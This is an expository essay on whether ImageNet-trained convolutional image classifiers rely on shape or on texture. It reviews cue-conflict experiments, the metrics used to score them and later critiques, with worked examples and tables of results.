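# Shape and texture in image classifiers: when models and people sort the same images by different attributes

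## How two attributes can pick out the same images

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "Indian elephant". Its developers collect photographs that people have labelled, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its labels match the ones people gave, without anyone specifying what an elephant looks like. A good classifier also agrees with people on most new photographs. But an elephant differs from a cat in many ways, including its outline, skin, colour and the places where people photograph it, and a classifier could use any of these differences to choose the right label.

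Research on shape and texture in image classifiers tries to establish which of the two a classifier uses. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, showed people and several standard classifiers the same pictures, including a cat with the skin of an elephant. People mostly classified the pictures by shape, while the classifiers mostly used texture. Texture bias became the usual description of these systems, but Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that the same kind of network depends mainly on the shape of small parts.

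### The network and its training images

Most of the classifiers in this research are convolutional networks. Such a network takes in a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer slides small filters over the grid. A filter is a block of weights, often about 3 by 3 pixels. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath, adds up the products, and replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The network uses the same filter at every position because a pattern that can appear in one part of an image can appear anywhere else (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those maps, and the process repeats over many layers. Between some layers, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so the network can still detect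 a pattern that has moved a little.

The last layer turns all this into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the answer. For a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, LeCun and colleagues report scores of 16 for Samoyed, 5.7 for papillon, 2.7 for Pomeranian and 0.4 for white wolf. Training computes an error by comparing the scores with the correct label, then changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. The label gives only the correct class, so the error doesn't depend on whether a score came from the dog's outline or its coat.

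The photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection organised by the nouns in WordNet, an English dictionary database. The full collection held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories by August 2014, but in this research the name nearly always means a subset made for a yearly competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes that subset, which has 1,000 classes, 120 of them dog breeds. Since 2012 it has had 1,281,167 training photographs, between 732 and 1,300 for each class. The organisers searched the web for each class's name and synonyms, then showed the results and a definition to paid crowd workers, who answered whether each picture contained such an object. A picture entered the set only if enough workers agreed that it did. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels.

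The labels are accurate, but each one records only that an image belongs to a category. A worker who accepted a picture of an elephant did not record whether the trunk, the grey hide or the waterhole convinced them.

In logic, the extension of a category is the set of things it applies to. For "elephant" as a category of images, the extension is every picture of an elephant, including those not yet taken. The thousand or so training photographs with that label are a small part of it. An attribute is a property of the depicted object, such as its shape or texture, by which a person or a classifier could sort the images. A cue is the evidence for one attribute in a particular image. In a picture of an elephant, for example, the contour of the ears is a shape cue and the wrinkles are a texture cue. Labels give a classifier part of a category's extension but don't specify which attribute to sort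 by. Two different attributes can pick out exactly the same images. Philosophers are familiar with this situation from concepts that apply to the same things but still seem to differ.

### Shape and texture

Geirhos and colleagues define an object's silhouette as its bounding contour in the two-dimensional image. They define shape more broadly, as the set of contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including contours inside the silhouette, such as the edge of an elephant's ear against its shoulder. The later dispute also concerns the difference in scale between global shape, which is the object's outline and overall layout, and local shape, which is the form of its small parts.

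Texture is an image region with spatially stationary statistics, which means statistics that stay the same from place to place. If someone cuts two patches out of a close-up of elephant hide, it is hard to tell which came from the left and which from the right, because the creases have much the same density and contrast in both. Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a measurement. They pass an image through a convolutional network and record how strongly each filter $i$ in a layer responds at each position $m$, written $F_{im}$. For every pair of filters they then compute

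$G_{ij} = \sum_m F_{im} F_{jm}$

The number $G_{ij}$ is large when filters $i$ and $j$ respond strongly in the same places. Since the sum runs over all positions, shuffling the positions doesn't change it, so the full table of these numbers (the Gram matrix) records which patterns occur together but not where. If we start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the matrices match those of a photograph of pebbles, we get a new image of pebbles in a different arrangement. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) still uses this measure, comparing several networks by the Gram matrices they produce.

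This definition covers more than surfaces. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture filled with bottles side by side as a texture, since any part of it looks statistically like any other part. A single bottle is not a texture, because its neck and base have different statistics. For many man-made objects, their texture images show the object repeated many times. A texture in this sense can therefore contain local shapes, such as the bottle necks, but it has no global shape. So a network that "uses texture" may be relying partly on small shapes.

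### Two rules with the same score

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cats and 100 of elephants. Every cat has a cat's outline and fur, and every elephant has an elephant's outline and bare, wrinkled skin. A rule that uses only the outline labels all 200 photographs correctly, and so does a rule that uses only the surface texture.

| Outline | Skin | In the training set | Answer of the outline rule | Answer of the skin rule |
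|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | 100 photographs | cat | cat |
| elephant | elephant | 100 photographs | elephant | elephant |
| cat | elephant | none | cat | elephant |
| elephant | cat | none | elephant | cat |

Sorting by shape and sorting by texture give different labels only for images that mix the two animals, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and the training set has no such images.

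A real classifier need not use one attribute alone, so the example needs a graded version. Let $s$ stand for shape and $t$ for texture, each with the value +1 for cat and −1 for elephant. The classifier multiplies each by a weight and adds them:

answer = sign of $(w_s s + w_t t)$

A positive total means "cat" and a negative total means "elephant". In every training photograph $s$ equals $t$, so the total is $w_s + w_t$ for a cat and $-(w_s + w_t)$ for an elephant. Any pair of weights with a positive sum therefore fits the training set perfectly. For example, the weights for shape and texture could be 0.9 and 0.1, or 0.1 and 0.9. They could also be 2 and −1, in which case the classifier would count cat fur as mild evidence against a cat.

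For the cat with elephant skin, $s$ is +1 and $t$ is −1, so the total is $w_s - w_t$. If $w_s$ is 0.9 and $w_t$ is 0.1, the total is +0.8 and the image is classified as a cat. If the weights are swapped, the total is −0.8 and the image is classified as an elephant. The photographs constrain only the sum of the weights, so they don't determine this difference.

Training does not determine the difference between $w_s$ and $w_t$ in this small model either. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies. Here the two inputs are always equal, so every step changes both weights by the same amount, and their difference stays at its starting value. A real network, though, computes shape and texture from pixels and may produce a stronger signal for one of them. Suppose texture enters as $2t$ and both weights start at zero. Each step then moves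 $w_t$ twice as far as $w_s$, and $w_t$ also multiplies a signal twice as large, so texture contributes four times as much as shape to the total. The classifier still scores 200 out of 200, and it calls the conflict image an elephant.

Machine learning researchers ordinarily test a classifier on photographs that were absent from its training. This catches a classifier that has only memorised its examples, but it does little to show whether a classifier relies on outline or skin. The organisers of ImageNet collected the test and training photographs in the same way, so where outline and skin go together in one set, they will go together in the other. Real collections do contain exceptions, such as hairless cats, but the accuracies of two rules can't differ by more than the share of test images on which the rules give different answers. If 2 of the 200 animals are hairless cats, the outline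 rule gets all 200 right and the skin rule gets at least 198, a gap of at most one percentage point, which could have many other causes.

### The view before 2018

For some years most researchers assumed that image classifiers relied more on shape than on texture. In the standard account, given by LeCun and colleagues in 2015, the first layer detects edges, the second detects arrangements of edges, the third may assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers detect objects as combinations of parts. A network would therefore recognise a car by its wheels and windows. Geirhos and colleagues, who named this the shape hypothesis, quote the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, who similarly wrote that a network "acquires complex knowledge about the kinds of shapes associated with each category".

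Several findings suggested that convolutional networks recognised objects by shape. When researchers visualised what activated units in the upper layers, they often found object parts. Shape was also known to be the most important cue for people, and convolutional networks were the best available predictors of activity in the brain regions people use to recognise objects. But the architecture alone is weak evidence that a network uses shape. Stacked filters can combine edges into parts and parts into objects, but pooling discards some information about position, and a network could also count how often certain small patterns occur anywhere in the image.

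Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested the idea on three convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They began with drawings of 61 everyday objects in colour, in greyscale and as solid black silhouettes. The networks labelled about 80 to 90 per cent of the colour drawings correctly. Their accuracy fell by about 15 points on greyscale drawings and by about 30 more on silhouettes, but remained far above the 1.6 per cent expected from guessing. People, who saw each drawing for a tenth of a second, also did worst on silhouettes, but were still about 20 points more accurate than the networks on them.

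The other experiments mostly compared similarity judgements. Kubilius and colleagues measured how much a network's internal responses differed between each pair of images, then checked whether people also judged the pairs with larger differences to be less alike. One set had nine invented shapes that differed both in overall proportions and in character (spiky, smooth or cube-like). People group them by character, as did the upper layers of the networks, although a pixel-by-pixel comparison groups them by proportions. With 36 letters from six invented alphabets, the networks accounted for all the variation in human judgements that any model could explain. A third set had 22 simple solids, each with two altered versions. One version changed a property that survives a change of viewpoint, such as whether the main axis is straight or curved. The other changed only a measurement, but the change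 in pixels was at least as large. People find the first kind of change more striking, and it usually changed the networks' responses more too.

The last set contained 54 photographs in which shape and category varied independently, so each object had nearly the same shape as one from another category. The networks matched human judgements of shape better than human judgements of category. Much simpler programs matched the shape judgements as well, which weakens this evidence.

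The experiments are good evidence that these networks register shape, and in a way that resembles human perception. They could not show which attribute decides the label, because none of them set shape against texture. Some set shape against pixel overlap, and the last set it against category. A silhouette has no texture, so in the weighted rule $t$ is zero and the total is $w_s s$. Any $w_s$ above zero gives the right answer. A classifier with weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.9 for texture would name every silhouette and every photograph correctly, but would still call the cat with elephant skin an elephant.

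Mistakes on silhouettes are weak evidence that networks decide mainly by shape, because a silhouette gives them nothing else to use. Kubilius and colleagues nevertheless interpreted some of the mistakes this way, such as when a network answered "grasshopper" to the silhouette of a bee. The 45-point fall from colour drawings to silhouettes is also weak evidence that networks rely on texture. Silhouettes look very unlike their training photographs, and Geirhos and colleagues point out that networks tend to perform badly after any such change, whatever cue it removes.

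A few results from the same years counted against the shape hypothesis. Geirhos and colleagues cite work by Ballester and de Araújo from 2016, in which networks did badly on sketches, which keep the shape and lose the texture. They also cite a finding by Gatys and colleagues that is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. A linear classifier that received only an image's Gram matrices, which sum over positions, labelled ImageNet photographs almost as accurately as the original network. Those matrices can still capture a good deal of local shape, because filters in the upper layers cover large patches, but the classifier recovered most labels without a record of where in the picture anything was. The evidence for shape and the evidence for texture would both appear if $w_s$ and $w_t$ were each above zero, so finding out which was larger required images in which shape and texture disagree.

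## The cat with elephant skin: images whose shape and texture disagree

Before testing images whose shape and texture disagreed, Geirhos and colleagues ran an older kind of test. They took 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and made three more versions of each: a greyscale copy, a black silhouette and an edge drawing. Another 48 photographs showed only textures, such as animal fur or rows of bottles. People recognised nearly all the original objects and textures. Four standard networks did too, because the researchers had kept only images that all four classified correctly. Greyscale made little difference. The networks did much worse than people on silhouettes, and the gap was wider on edge drawings.

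As with the silhouettes of Kubilius and colleagues, this is weak evidence that networks need texture, because the networks had seen nothing like these images in training. Geirhos and colleagues therefore wanted images that looked more like photographs and contained evidence for two classes. Either class would then be a reasonable answer, and they could see which one a network gave.

### How style transfer makes a conflict image

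*Image Style Transfer Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2016) introduced a method for repainting a photograph in the style of an artwork. The method needs two source images and a convolutional network already trained to recognise objects. The paper used VGG-19, which has 16 convolutional layers. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the pixels of a new image change. The following steps put elephant skin on a cat.

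1. Pass the cat photograph through the network and store the response of every filter at every position in one of the upper layers. These responses are the content features. They record which patterns occur and where, but leave the exact pixels fairly free.
2. Pass the elephant skin through the same network and compute its Gram matrices, the texture measure from the previous section, for several layers.
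3. Start a new image from random noise, pass it through the network and measure how far it is from both targets. The content error adds up the squared differences from the cat's stored responses. The style error does the same for the elephant skin's Gram matrices.
4. Combine the two errors, work out how each pixel affects the total, and change all the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces it. Repeat until the image matches both targets reasonably well.

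The total error is

$L = \alpha L_{content} + \beta L_{style}$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the importance of each target. In the artistic examples, a ratio $\alpha/\beta$ of 1 to 10 left the photograph easy to recognise with little of the painting's style. A ratio of 1 to 10,000 gave a textured version of the painting with hardly any of the photograph in it.

Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that content and style can't be separated completely, and that usually no image matches both targets perfectly. The edges and colours of the result change to suit the style image. The style can also include small pieces of structure. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* had already shown this by applying the Gram matrices to an ordinary photograph. The new image lost the overall layout but kept local arrangements, and using more layers kept larger regions intact.

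### The experiment with people and networks

The 160 objects and 48 textures came from 16 categories, each with ten objects and three textures. Five categories were animals (cat, dog, bear, elephant and bird), five were vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane), and six were household objects (knife, bottle, oven, chair, keyboard and clock). Geirhos and colleagues made 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, five for each pairing of a shape category with a texture category. They left out the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category and analyzed the other 1,200.

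The four networks were AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, all convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers converted the networks' 1,000 possible labels into the 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counted as "cat".

Ten people classified the same images in a dark cabin. In each trial they saw a small square for 300 milliseconds, then the image, then 200 milliseconds of visual noise, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. The noise limits further processing in the brain, which makes for a fairer comparison with networks whose signals pass through the layers only once. The main text gives the image's duration as 300 milliseconds and the appendix gives it as 200, but only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds. Participants were asked which category they saw and told there was no right or wrong answer. Nine experiments, including the ones without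 conflict and several controls, involved 97 people and 48,560 trials in total.

When people's answers matched one of the two classes in the image, they chose the shape class 95.9 per cent of the time. The figure was 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16. For the cat with elephant skin, ResNet-50 assigned a probability of 63.9 per cent to Indian elephant, 26.4 to indri (a kind of lemur) and 9.6 to black swan. For the original photograph, its top answer was tabby cat, at 71.1 per cent.

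The preference for texture also appeared in networks other than these four: a much deeper one, a wider one, a very compact one, and one trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

Two more groups of ten people saw the conflict images with different instructions. Those told to ignore texture gave almost the same answers as the first group. Those told to ignore shape and click on the texture category still showed a substantial shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that people use shape by default and find it very hard to ignore.

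### How the shape bias score works

The percentages above are shape bias scores. If $n_s$ is the number of images answered with the shape class and $n_t$ the number answered with the texture class, then

shape bias = $n_s / (n_s + n_t)$

Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, published the two parts of this fraction separately. Their ResNet-50 gave the shape class for 11.7 per cent of the conflict images and the texture class for 48.4 per cent, so its shape bias was

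$11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 0.195$

or 19.5 per cent. Out of 1,200 images, this is about 140 shape answers and 581 texture answers. The network gave some third class for the remaining 479 images, or 39.9 per cent, and these drop out of the score. If it labelled the cat with elephant skin a bird, for example, the image would not count at all.

The score therefore measures which cue decides the answer when shape and texture disagree, and only on images where the network recognised one of them. The number of discarded images also suggests that style transfer reduced the problem of unfamiliar images without removing it. Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the images seemed hard for both people and networks.

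The percentages vary between copies of the same network. Hermann and colleagues trained their own AlexNet and VGG-16 and measured shape biases of 28.2 and 11.2 per cent, compared with 42.9 and 17.2 in the original experiment. All four scores are below 50 per cent, which indicates a preference for texture. But the two copies of AlexNet differ by almost 15 points, so a small difference between architectures is weak evidence that one relies more on shape than the other.

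### Whether the networks were choosing texture

Burgert and colleagues object that the transferred textures contain more than texture. In their example of a boat with the texture of chairs, colour and pieces of chair contour are transferred along with the pattern. We would expect this from the method, since Gram matrices from upper layers preserve local structure, and from source images such as the rows of bottles. A network that classifies the image as a chair may therefore have recognised part of a chair's outline.

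In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how well the method separates shape from texture. They compared the classes that networks recognised best in conflict images with those they recognised best in silhouettes and edge drawings. If style transfer preserved shape as a whole, recognition of the shape class should correlate with performance on both, but it correlated mainly with performance on edge drawings. Recognition of the texture class also correlated with performance on the silhouettes and edge drawings, which suggests that the textures carried some shape information.

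I think this objection is right about the name of the effect, because "texture" here has to include colour and local shape. But the networks still chose the class that supplied the surface pattern over the class that supplied the overall form.

Burgert and colleagues' second objection is that style transfer also covers the background, so an airplane with clock texture has clocks in the sky around it. Convolutional networks combine evidence from all positions, which gives the texture class more evidence than the shape class. For example, under the weighted rule from the previous section, a classifier with $w_s = 0.6$ and $w_t = 0.4$ favours shape. For a cat with elephant skin and equally strong cues, the total is +0.2 and the answer is "cat". If the background doubles the strength of the texture signal, the total becomes $0.6 - 0.8 = -0.2$ and the answer is "elephant".

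In a related control, Geirhos and colleagues had cut texture photographs to the outlines of other objects, left the background white, and shown the results to 32 people and the same networks. People still favoured shape, but the networks had a weaker texture bias than before, so the background probably accounts for some of the original effect. Geirhos and colleagues consider this control harder to interpret, since an outline filled with a texture doesn't separate shape and texture as cleanly as they think style transfer does.

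*Position*, a 2026 paper on the evidence for texture bias, uses minimal, tightly controlled images to compare conflict tests with tests that suppress one cue. It finds that standard convolutional networks consistently favor texture over global shape when the two conflict. This supports the direction of the original result with different images.

Hermann and colleagues also point out that the method is circular. Style transfer defines texture by the responses of a network trained on ImageNet, and the experiment then tests other networks trained on ImageNet. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* found that the synthesis failed when the network had random weights, so the method depends on what the network has learned. An elephant texture made this way may be easier for a similar network to recognise than for a person. VGG-16, a slightly smaller relative of VGG-19, had the lowest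 shape bias of the four networks, which fits this concern, but one case is weak evidence.

### Whether people were choosing shape

The response screen may have affected the human result, because people answered by clicking icons. Burgert and colleagues argue that the icons looked like silhouettes and could have encouraged people to match outlines, especially when they were unsure. Nobody appears to have repeated the human conflict test with word labels. Burgert and colleagues' own human experiment used a grid of category names, but its images had a weakened cue rather than two conflicting ones.

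The icons may matter less than whether people could recognise the textures. Kim and colleagues showed 22 people examples, then asked them to name both classes in the old conflict images. The participants named the shape class correctly 78 per cent of the time and the texture class 42 per cent. They also agreed with each other much less about texture. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture.

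Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the answers of the people whom Geirhos and colleagues had told to respond by texture, and found that only 14.2 per cent were correct, compared with the 6.25 per cent expected from guessing. Yet people had recognised almost all of the original texture photographs, so either style transfer made the textures harder to identify or the conflicting shape got in the way, and probably both.

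We can estimate roughly how much this could raise the human score. Suppose someone has no preference between shape and texture, so they name whichever cue they recognise and choose at random when they recognise both. Suppose also that recognising one cue doesn't affect the chance of recognising the other. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, this person would recognise only the shape in about 45 per cent of images, only the texture in 9 per cent, and both in 33 per cent. Splitting the last group evenly gives 62 per cent shape answers and 26 per cent texture answers, which is a shape bias of 71 per cent.

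Replacing the 42 per cent for texture with the 14.2 per cent from the laboratory raises the result to 89 per cent. This estimate is probably too high, because the people in the laboratory may have seen some textures but been unable to avoid clicking on the shape. Both estimates are below the observed 95.9 per cent, but much of the gap between 50 and 95.9 could come from textures that people couldn't identify.

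The control with filled outlines is better evidence of a real preference, because its textures were pieces of ordinary photographs and people still favoured shape. But people answered with the same icons there, and a filled outline resembles a silhouette icon even more closely than a stylised image does. I still expect that repeating the experiment with words instead of icons would show a preference for shape, though with a different exact figure, because independent evidence from psychology suggests that shape is people's main cue for recognising objects.

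### What the ratio and the label list leave out

Kim and colleagues also have two objections to the scoring. The first is that the ratio doesn't show how well a network recognises either cue. A network that gives the shape class for 8 per cent of images and the texture class for 2 per cent has a shape bias of 80 per cent, the same as a network that gives them for 80 and 20 per cent. A network's shape bias can also rise without any improvement in recognising shape, if the network gets worse at recognising texture.

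This matters most when researchers use the score to track progress towards human-like vision. The simplest remedy is to publish both counts alongside the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues did. The objection is less serious for the original comparison, because its claim was about which cue determines the classification, not how well networks recognise each one.

The second objection is that the test covers only 16 categories, while the networks learned 1,000 labels. Suppose a network's first answer for an image is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". Rabbits are not among the 16 categories, so the test records "cat" and attributes the answer to a cue that did not produce the network's first choice.

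Kim and colleagues measured shape bias with both the restricted and the full list of labels, and the difference was small. ResNet-50 scored 22.2 per cent with the restricted list and 19.4 per cent with the full one, VGG-16 scored 11.3 and 9.9 per cent, and AlexNet scored 26.4 and 20.0 per cent. Restricting the labels slightly raised these networks' measured shape bias, so it can't explain their preference for texture. People also had only 16 categories to choose from, so giving networks the same choice seems reasonable when comparing them with people.

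### REFINED-BIAS and its separate images for each cue

Kim and colleagues built a replacement benchmark called REFINED-BIAS. It has 20 classes, each with 300 source photographs. They chose ten classes, including clock, hourglass and iPod, because people can recognise them by shape. They chose the other ten, including strawberry, cheetah, brain coral and dishrag, for their texture.

Each shape image was made by finding the object's region with segmentation software, blurring its interior to suppress the texture, and drawing the remaining contours in white on black. Each texture image was made by cutting patches of several sizes from inside the object, away from its edge, and rearranging them. Images that looked wrong by eye were discarded, though the main tests gave similar results without this step. People recognised 99 per cent of the shape images and 87 per cent of the texture images. Agreement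 was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.29 for the old textures.

The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of labels. If that position is $r_i$ for image $i$, and there are $N$ images, then

$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{r_i}$

An image contributes 1 if the correct class comes first, 1/2 if second and 1/100 if hundredth. For three images with the correct class in first, second and fourth place, the sensitivity is $(1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3$, or about 0.58. Kim and colleagues calculate sensitivity separately for the shape images and the texture images, then define texture preference as texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities.

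Kim and colleagues report a texture preference of 0.49 for ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the old conflict images. The sensitivities in their appendix, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give 0.50. By either figure the network appears to have no preference, and they take this as support for the view that ResNet-50 does not depend strongly on texture.

The new measure uses images that are easier to recognise, and its two sensitivities contain more information than one ratio. For example, a network's shape bias can rise without the network getting better at recognising shape. This happened with adversarial training, which trains a network on images with small pixel changes designed to mislead it. In the strongest case tested, it raised ResNet-50's shape bias on the old images from 22 to 74 per cent, but on the new images shape sensitivity fell from 0.56 to 0.43 and texture sensitivity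 fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

Something similar happens when engineers compress a network by storing its numbers less precisely. Stronger compression raises shape bias on the conflict images, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs and sensitivity to both cues on the new benchmark. Across ResNet-50 networks with different training, those that are more accurate on ImageNet tend to be more sensitive to each cue, a joint increase that a ratio could not show.

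### How far the new benchmark can be trusted

BagNets are networks that classify an image from small patches without using the arrangement of the patches. The BagNet limited to patches 9 pixels wide had a shape sensitivity of 0.05, and the one with 33-pixel patches reached 0.24. Both had texture sensitivities above 0.7. Reassuringly, the shape images therefore seem to require information from larger areas than the texture images do.

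The main validation in Kim and colleagues is less convincing. They compared a standard ResNet-50 with 31 others given additional kinds of training. They predicted in advance that shape preference would increase in four groups, including networks trained on images with altered textures, and that adversarial training would have no effect. REFINED-BIAS produced this pattern and the old test did not, but the predicted pattern is an assumption. Adversarially trained networks might really favour shape when the cues conflict, even though they recognise both cues less well when each appears alone.

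The outcome also depends on the choice of classes. When Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with classes that were not distinctive in shape or texture, none of the four expected increases was statistically significant, and adversarial training did have a significant effect. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. If so, the results show how networks classify objects chosen to suit the test, and most of the 1,000 ImageNet classes were not chosen for distinctive shape or texture.

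The choice of classes affects the 0.49 figure more directly. The shape images show things like hourglasses and the texture images things like strawberries, so the ratio compares performance on different objects. If the researchers had picked harder textures, texture sensitivity would have been lower and the same network would have appeared biased toward shape. A score near one half means that ResNet-50 did about equally well on these two sets of images.

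Unfamiliar images are still a problem, and they may affect the two cues unequally. The shape images are white lines on black, which look very unlike a photograph, while the texture images are made of photographic patches. On average, convolutional networks put the right class first for 46 per cent of the shape images and 63 per cent of the texture images. Kim and colleagues point out that these figures are much higher than the 4 and 21 per cent that networks reach on the old conflict images with the full label list. That comparison somewhat favours the new images, because a network can give only one first answer to a conflict image, so an answer that matches one cue counts as a miss for the other.

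My main reservation is that REFINED-BIAS never puts the cues in conflict. It measures sensitivity, meaning how well a network recognises the class carried by one cue on its own. Kim and colleagues say that their ratio still measures preference, and does so more precisely, but sensitivity and preference can differ. The earlier classifier with weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.9 for texture classifies every silhouette correctly, and would do the same for every texture-only image. Its preference on the new benchmark would therefore be exactly 0.5, even though it follows texture whenever the cues conflict.

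Real networks show a similar difference. The table gives both sensitivities for several convolutional networks, the shape preference that follows from them, and the shape bias that Kim and colleagues measured on the old 16-category images.

| Network | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, separate cues | Shape bias, conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 0.05 | 0.72 | 7% | 7% |
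| AlexNet | 0.36 | 0.56 | 39% | 26% |
| VGG-16 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 45% | 11% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| ResNet-152 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 55% | 29% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.69 | 0.52 | 57% | 50% |

ResNet-152 recognises the shape images better than the texture images, but still answers by texture in most of the conflicts that count towards its score. VGG-16 recognises shape and texture about equally well when they are shown separately, but has one of the strongest texture preferences when they conflict. Since the two tests use different classes and differently made images, the table can't prove that texture overrides shapes the same network recognises well. It does show that the 0.49 on one test and the 0.77 on the other need not contradict each other.

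### Which part of the original finding survives

The finding about networks still holds as a claim about preference. When an image combines the overall shape of one class with the surface pattern of another, standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet usually choose the class of the surface pattern. This pattern includes colour and small shapes, and it also appears in the background, which probably makes the effect look larger. The contrast with people holds too, though 95.9 per cent probably overestimates how strongly people prefer shape.

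The experiment doesn't show that these networks fail to register shape, or that they need texture to recognise an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues make the second point by distinguishing preference for a cue from reliance on it, which is how much accuracy falls when that cue is weakened or removed. A network can follow one cue over the other because that cue is more prominent in the image, even if the network could do nearly as well without it. In an ordinary photograph of an elephant, the outline and the skin support the same answer, and a test in which they conflict doesn't measure how often the network would still be right if one of them were missing.

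## Removing shape, texture or colour one at a time

A classifier can follow the same cue in every conflict without needing that cue to label images correctly. Suppose the classifier with weights of 0.1 for shape and 0.9 for texture has to label 100 photographs of cats and elephants. The skin is clearly visible in 60, but in the other 40 the animal is too far away for its skin to show, so $t$ is zero. The classifier labels all 100 correctly, using shape alone for those 40, though it still calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant.

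If we remove texture from every photograph, accuracy stays at 100 per cent, as it did with the silhouettes. If we remove shape instead, the classifier still gets the 60 close-ups right, but the 40 distant animals give a total of zero. It has to guess on those and gets about 20 right, so its accuracy falls to about 80 per cent. The classifier therefore relies on shape for its accuracy, even though it follows texture whenever the two conflict.

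Real networks could behave in the same way. When Geirhos and colleagues showed ResNet-50 a picture of elephant skin alone, it gave Indian elephant a probability of 81.4 per cent. The skin was enough for that answer, but the network might do just as well without it on an ordinary photograph. Burgert and colleagues tried to measure how much networks depend on each cue by weakening one at a time and counting the additional mistakes.

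### The images and the four transformations

They took 800 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. Most were the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the set favours typical views. For airplane, knife and oven there were too few of these, and the researchers added more by hand. Each image was 224 pixels square, and they altered it in four ways:

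- To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the nine patches. A patch is about 75 pixels wide, so a dog's head may stay in one piece but end up below its tail.
- To disrupt local shape, they used a 6 by 6 grid. These patches are about 37 pixels wide, and the head itself is now usually in pieces.
- To weaken texture, they used a bilateral filter. It replaces each pixel with an average of the pixels around it, and neighbours of a very different colour count for less. Hairs in a patch of fur differ only a little, so they blend into a smooth surface. Where a dark ear meets a bright sky, the sky hardly affects the average on the ear's side, and the edge stays fairly sharp.
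- To remove colour, they converted the image to greyscale, which keeps only brightness.

Each of the twenty participants saw any given photograph in only one version, for 200 milliseconds, followed by visual noise. They then clicked on one of 16 category names, listed alphabetically, or on a button marked "not clear". Using names instead of silhouette icons avoids the objection that the icons push people towards shape.

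For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities of all the ImageNet classes within a category. They counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total exceeded 0.5.

### What people and networks lost

The table gives relative accuracy, which is accuracy on the altered images divided by accuracy on the originals. ConvNeXtV2 is a newer convolutional network. ViT is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with every other. The CLIP model is also a vision transformer, but one trained to match images with captions.

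| | Global shape | Local shape | Texture | Colour | Accuracy on originals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 | 0.954 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 | 0.931 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 0.949 | 0.647 | 0.925 | 0.969 | 0.940 |
| ViT | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 | 0.929 |
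| CLIP | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 | 0.936 |

The standard ResNet-50 labelled 95.4 per cent of the originals correctly, or about 763 of the 800. After the 6 by 6 shuffle its absolute accuracy was

$0.276 \times 0.954 = 0.263$

or about 211 images. The same calculation for people gives $0.763 \times 0.969$, or 73.9 per cent. (An appendix to the paper labels the same figures as plain accuracies. People would then have done better on greyscale images than on the originals, so the division is probably the right reading.)

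The standard ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy with the texture filter and almost three quarters with the 6 by 6 shuffle. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture. They suggest that the networks in the conflict experiment may have been responding to local shape.

The size of the drop depends partly on the scoring rule. If the highest-scoring category counts as the answer even when its probability is below 0.5, the figure rises from 0.276 to 0.361 for local shape and from 0.795 to 0.840 for texture, but the order stays the same.

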